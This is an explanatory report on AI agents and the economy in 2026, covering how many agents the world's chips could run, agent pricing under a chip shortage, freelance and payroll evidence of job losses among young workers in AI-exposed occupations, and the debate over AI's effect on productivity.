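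Elliot Stewart's *Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026 reports that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of that range, with 30 to 60 million agents. The chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week. The agents using the most capable models would therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

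### What those hours are worth

These totals hold only if every chip runs agents all the time, with none used for training new models, research or ordinary chat, and if companies can build data centres fast enough to house the chips. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume more cautiously that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. On that basis, the most capable agents would work as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees. Agents that need supervision will also sit idle at times while they wait for a person, as they do at Anthropic.

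An hour of an agent's time is also not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Agents often finish in minutes what takes a person hours, which makes the estimate too low. They also fail at many tasks, which makes it too high. More chips would not prevent some of these failures, such as the agent overlooking the electricity bill. When Epoch AI estimated earlier that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, it cautioned that people can do many tasks that AI cannot, however much computing power it has.

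Hardware therefore seems unlikely to rule out a large virtual workforce, if someone can build a virtual worker that needs no more computing power than today's agents. But a virtual worker might need more. If making one reliable required ten agents to attempt every task and check one another, the same chips would support a tenth as many workers.

### Demand is growing faster than supply

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to account for memory and the connections between chips. Both matter a great deal to agents, because a processor spends much of its time fetching their long contexts from memory.

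In May, Epoch estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figure is based on how many tokens Google and other providers process. As a check, Epoch looked at companies that use AI heavily, such as Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips in the table could supply that many for short requests, but would struggle to for the longest ones.

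At Epoch's May growth rates, demand would overtake even a supply six times as large in about 20 months, or in 28 months if supply grew 4.6-fold a year. But these growth rates are only rough guides to scarcity, because some of the extra tokens come from small models that need little hardware, and token counts do not show how many of them do.

Computing power for AI showed signs of running short this spring. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic's subscribers began reaching their usage limits faster at busy times, and that OpenAI started closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding agent surged. In November, Epoch AI still wrote on its page *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

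### When agents are scarce

If chips are scarce, the price of an agent depends on both its running cost and what employers will pay. By Epoch's figures for heavy coding use, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second costs about $1.50 an hour with Kimi K2.6 and $7.50 with Claude Opus 4.7. Both are far below most professional wages in rich countries.

An employer should pay no more for a run than the expected saving in wages minus the review cost (pH − r in the cost formula). Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at work that takes a person an hour, and review costs $10. A company that would otherwise pay a bookkeeper $40 can pay up to $22 for the run, and one that would pay a software engineer $120 can pay up to $86. If there are enough chips for both, competing providers have to charge close to the cost of running the agent, and the employers keep most of the saving. If there are only enough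 chips for the engineering work, software companies can bid the price above $22, and the bookkeeper remains cheaper than the agent.

A chip shortage would therefore protect lower-paid work from automation first, even where agents could do it well. The price would settle near the value of the least valuable work that chips are still used for. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an autonomous agent is priced in much the same way, at what it could produce by itself.

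AI companies can also keep scarce chips for themselves. A company that expects its agents to help build a better model may value an hour of their work at more than an accounting firm would pay for it.

In May, Epoch predicted a milder version of this. It expected tokens from large models to become more expensive, and developers to reserve those models for the most productive uses, such as coding. Everyday users would move to smaller models, which improve so quickly that they would soon match today's large ones.

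### Competition and open-weight models

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that AI developers will probably become low-margin suppliers of a commodity, with little power over prices. He considers the shortage temporary because this year's surge in demand came from a single use, software development, and companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on new data centres.

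Li and Bye's revenue figures show how the shortage could become a glut. If a fifth of the projected computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold each year. For that fifth to sell for $1 trillion, prices would have to fall by 60 to 80%.

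Competition also comes from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In May, output tokens from one such model, Kimi K2.6, cost $4 per million, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is gross profit and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If so, competition could at most halve the price of GPT-5.5, and the rest of the difference is due to GPT-5.5 being more expensive to run.

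Open-weight models have not taken over the market. Epoch judged one of them, Kimi K2.6, about as capable as GPT-5, which was nine months old by then. Six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which publish their models' weights, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers are also quickly cutting the price of a given level of performance.

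Competition between developers cannot end a chip shortage, because open-weight models need chips too. Even if every developer sold at cost, employers would bid against one another for computing power, and the extra money would go to chip owners or memory makers. Models that need less hardware help more. The same chips can run at least 30 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents as Fable 5 agents, so work that the cheaper model can do well should stay cheap even when the best models are scarce. That may soon include matching payments to invoices, if it doesn't already. Advice on a disputed tax bill may need the newest model for longer, so its price could stay much closer to an accountant's fee.

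## Surveys and labour-market statistics

If agents were already replacing many workers, freelancers would be getting fewer offers, payrolls would be shrinking in some occupations, and output per worker would be rising. As of late 2026, there are signs of this in freelance work and in the employment of young people. National employment and productivity figures show very little, but AI's effect so far is likely small enough that it probably wouldn't show up in them.

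### What workers and firms report

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is the poll that comes closest to asking about replacement. In July, Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common example, at 7% of respondents.

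AI usually does only part of a task. Among people who design software, 57% use AI for it, but only 10% have handed over all or nearly all of the work. That last share is below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. People said they saved time on 53% of the tasks where AI does most or all of the work, compared with 37% where it only helps. About one in six tasks took longer than before. Two thirds of AI's output needed at most minor edits, but workers used only 6% of it unchanged, so nearly all of it still took some of a person's time.

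Ipsos questioned only people in work, so the poll could not count people who had lost their jobs to AI. It also does not show what happened to the colleagues and contractors. An accountant who stopped giving the bank reconciliation to a junior would answer yes whether the junior had moved to other work or left the firm.

Scientists seem to spend the time they save on more science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI. They said it saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. If every stage of research sped up equally, saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would allow about 21% more research. But a large share of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Testing has become the bottleneck, and many also want better ways to check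 AI output. The seven-hour figure is less certain than the shift towards testing, because Google sells AI to researchers and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

Surveys of firms also suggest that AI mostly assists. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of businesses in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives used AI around the start of 2026. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe AI use in American firms as widespread but shallow. Executives at these firms report larger productivity gains than appear in their firms' figures, and the gains seem to come more from innovation and new demand than from cutting costs.

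*The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports a survey that asked firms directly about jobs. It subtracts the percentage of firms that cut staff because of AI from the percentage that added staff. The result was zero for 2024 and −5 points for 2025, and firms expected −2 for 2026. This balance counts every firm equally, so a company that cuts 4,000 posts cancels out a small one that hires a single analyst. Large companies expected −13 points and small ones +3, so the effect on the number of jobs could be considerably worse than the overall balance suggests. In a related survey, only 22% of companies' AI projects were aimed at software that acts without human intervention.

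### Freelance work

The freelance market is the closest existing equivalent to a market for virtual workers, because clients buy computer work from people they may never meet. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains why AI should replace freelancers before employees. A client can stop posting projects without paying severance, and most projects are well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the company.

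Demand for some freelance work fell within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million postings up to July 2023. The study found that demand for easily automated work fell 21% relative to work that depends on manual skills. Demand for writing fell most, by 30%.

Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, gives more recent figures for Upwork. The data company Vollna counted over 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29% and the whole market by 19%. Upwork's managers have said that AI is clearly hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

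In the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% from a year earlier, while average revenue per contract fell 13%. Clients therefore spent about 65% more on this work.

Declines in nearly every category may also have causes other than AI, such as a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared work more and less exposed to AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%, far less than in the raw counts. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to find freelancers more interchangeable,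 perhaps because AI has narrowed the differences in what freelancers deliver.

In November, OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, which reports that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same line of work and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore appear to be buying bigger projects instead of paying more per hour.

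These figures don't measure how much freelance work AI has replaced. A client who gets a product description from ChatGPT never posts the project, so it is missing from both groups in the comparison. If AI eliminated many small projects and left the large ones, freelancers could lose a lot of work even while the average budget rose. Both companies also benefit from a favourable result, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns money from the projects. Upwork also uses OpenAI's models across its own products, according to OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development*.

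Clients' spending records show the loss of freelance work. beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts* relays a study of businesses that use Ramp's expense-management software. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance marketplaces' share of these businesses' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. AI's share grew more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share shrank, so most of the AI spending was not money diverted from freelancers.

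The decline in writing looks large next to the best agent's score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, but the projects in that test are weighted towards design and video. Clients may also accept lower quality from ChatGPT because it costs them almost nothing.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most people have an employer, and payroll records are the best way to look for AI's effects on them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for 25,000 American firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million of the workers studied. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by their exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of their work language models could speed up. The table shows annual employment growth between ChatGPT's release and April 2026.

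| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over the whole period, the number of young workers fell by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 7% in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides rose.

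These figures extend "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment in exposed occupations had begun to fall among young people, with no similar fall among older workers. If AI lets the same team do more, the easiest way for a firm to save money is to hire fewer beginners, even if the assistant helps new workers most, as it did in the customer-support study.

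The lab also compared employment with Anthropic's records of how people in each occupation use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where more of the use was automation. Their employment had no clear relationship with augmentation. This is consistent with AI replacing some workers and helping others, but it is only a correlation. Anthropic also defines automation broadly enough to include small requests within work that a person still does.

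The Budget Lab at Yale, by contrast, used a monthly government survey of households and found little relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in total employment. The result held in a follow-up study that accounted for other differences between occupations.

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible, because the Stanford study also finds only modest differences when all ages are combined. In its sample, 7.4% of workers are aged 22 to 25, and 38% of all workers are in the most exposed occupations. If young people were spread evenly across occupations, those in the most exposed ones would be about 2.8% of all workers. Employment in this group has grown 5.8 percentage points a year more slowly than among young people in the least exposed occupations. That would lower total employment by only about 0.16% a year, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss.

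The payroll data leave out firms that opened or closed during the five years, because the lab follows a fixed set of firms. If young people increasingly work for new companies, the data exaggerate their employment losses.

### The dispute over interest rates and timing

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to measure because it was released while interest rates were rising. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Software companies had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, and many stopped when it became expensive. Programming is also one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so a fall in junior hiring caused by interest rates could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT.

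Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the pattern remains when they control for interest rates and remote work, and when they exclude the technology industry. The decline also deepened in the nine months after they first published their findings. Higher interest rates are unlikely to explain this, because the Federal Reserve had begun cutting rates in late 2024.

The Stanford lab's review of the debate cites several papers that disagree. One, by Tucker, finds that after adjustment some of the decline in hiring may have started before ChatGPT, when AI could hardly have been the cause. Lambert and Schindler find that exposure to remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring. This explanation is hard to rule out because largely the same jobs are exposed to remote work and AI. If people can do a job entirely through a computer, a language model can also do much of it.

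Comparing firms within an industry should help separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, since the firms face similar rates. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but no connection between that pattern and whether employers encouraged the use of AI. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it isn't decisive because many people use AI at work without encouragement.

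AI has probably contributed to the recent decline, but how much of the 2023 fall it caused is very uncertain. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come.

### Data centres and productivity

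AI also affects the economy through the money companies spend on it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no agent ever runs there, so growth from construction is not evidence that AI is doing people's work.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced some growth elsewhere.

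*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The building boom and the rise in share prices, which made people wealthier and more willing to spend, together raised GDP by about 0.6%. Furman cautions in *What If?*, a page on his simulations, that this model tends to show small responses and may understate effects.

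Neither number includes any productivity gains from AI, which Furman describes as "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he suggested in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. American output per hour grew by 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in all, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the increase. His guess is close to the 0.3% implied by Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026.

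Others think larger gains are already visible. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's argument that revised employment figures had begun to reveal them. The government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so fewer people had produced the country's output than economists thought. The economist Torsten Slok still saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. A month later, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas sided with Brynjolfsson.

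The sceptics have the better evidence so far. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or use what they have more intensively. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of productivity that removes both effects. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small group of industries produced most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but this explains little of the national increase. Carollo and colleagues add that the increase seems to have begun before generative AI spread.

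The Stanford lab keeps a broader list of twelve indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the latter two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. But this share was already rising long before agents existed, so it is weak evidence about AI.

### Why the effects are still small

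Poor measurement explains some of the uncertainty. The February revision removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25% of American payroll employment. That is nearly as large as the whole productivity effect that Korinek and colleagues' figures imply. With data this imprecise, economists can't distinguish a gain of 0.3% from no gain at all. Early costs may also hide benefits. Furman says some firms are temporarily less productive because they employ people to work out how to use AI, while perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use it and gained a lot. But measurement problems of this size could not hide the replacement of, say, one worker in twenty, so the effects so far must be small.

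A more important reason is that agents fall short of employers' standards. When Epoch tried to automate its own tasks in October, it rejected or sent back every piece of work, and few people in its poll had handed a whole task over to AI. This explanation also fits where the losses have appeared, in writing, translation and customer service, which are among the work that language models do best.

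Slow adoption matters as well. Demand for freelancers has fallen noticeably, while total employment has hardly changed. If quality were the only obstacle, we might expect staff writers and translators to lose work about as fast as freelancers, so the difference suggests that firms take longer to reorganise than to stop posting projects. De Lima and colleagues report that companies considered only 37% of their AI initiatives live and delivering value. But part of the difference between freelancers and employees may still come from what agents can do, because freelancers sell separate tasks, which are easier for agents than whole jobs.

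Much of the data also predates the best agents. The payroll figures end in April 2026, Siddiq and Zhang's contract data end in March, and De Lima and colleagues' survey on jobs dates from November 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Most of these statistics therefore describe an economy with assistants and early agents, and any effect of the agents now on sale would appear only in later figures.
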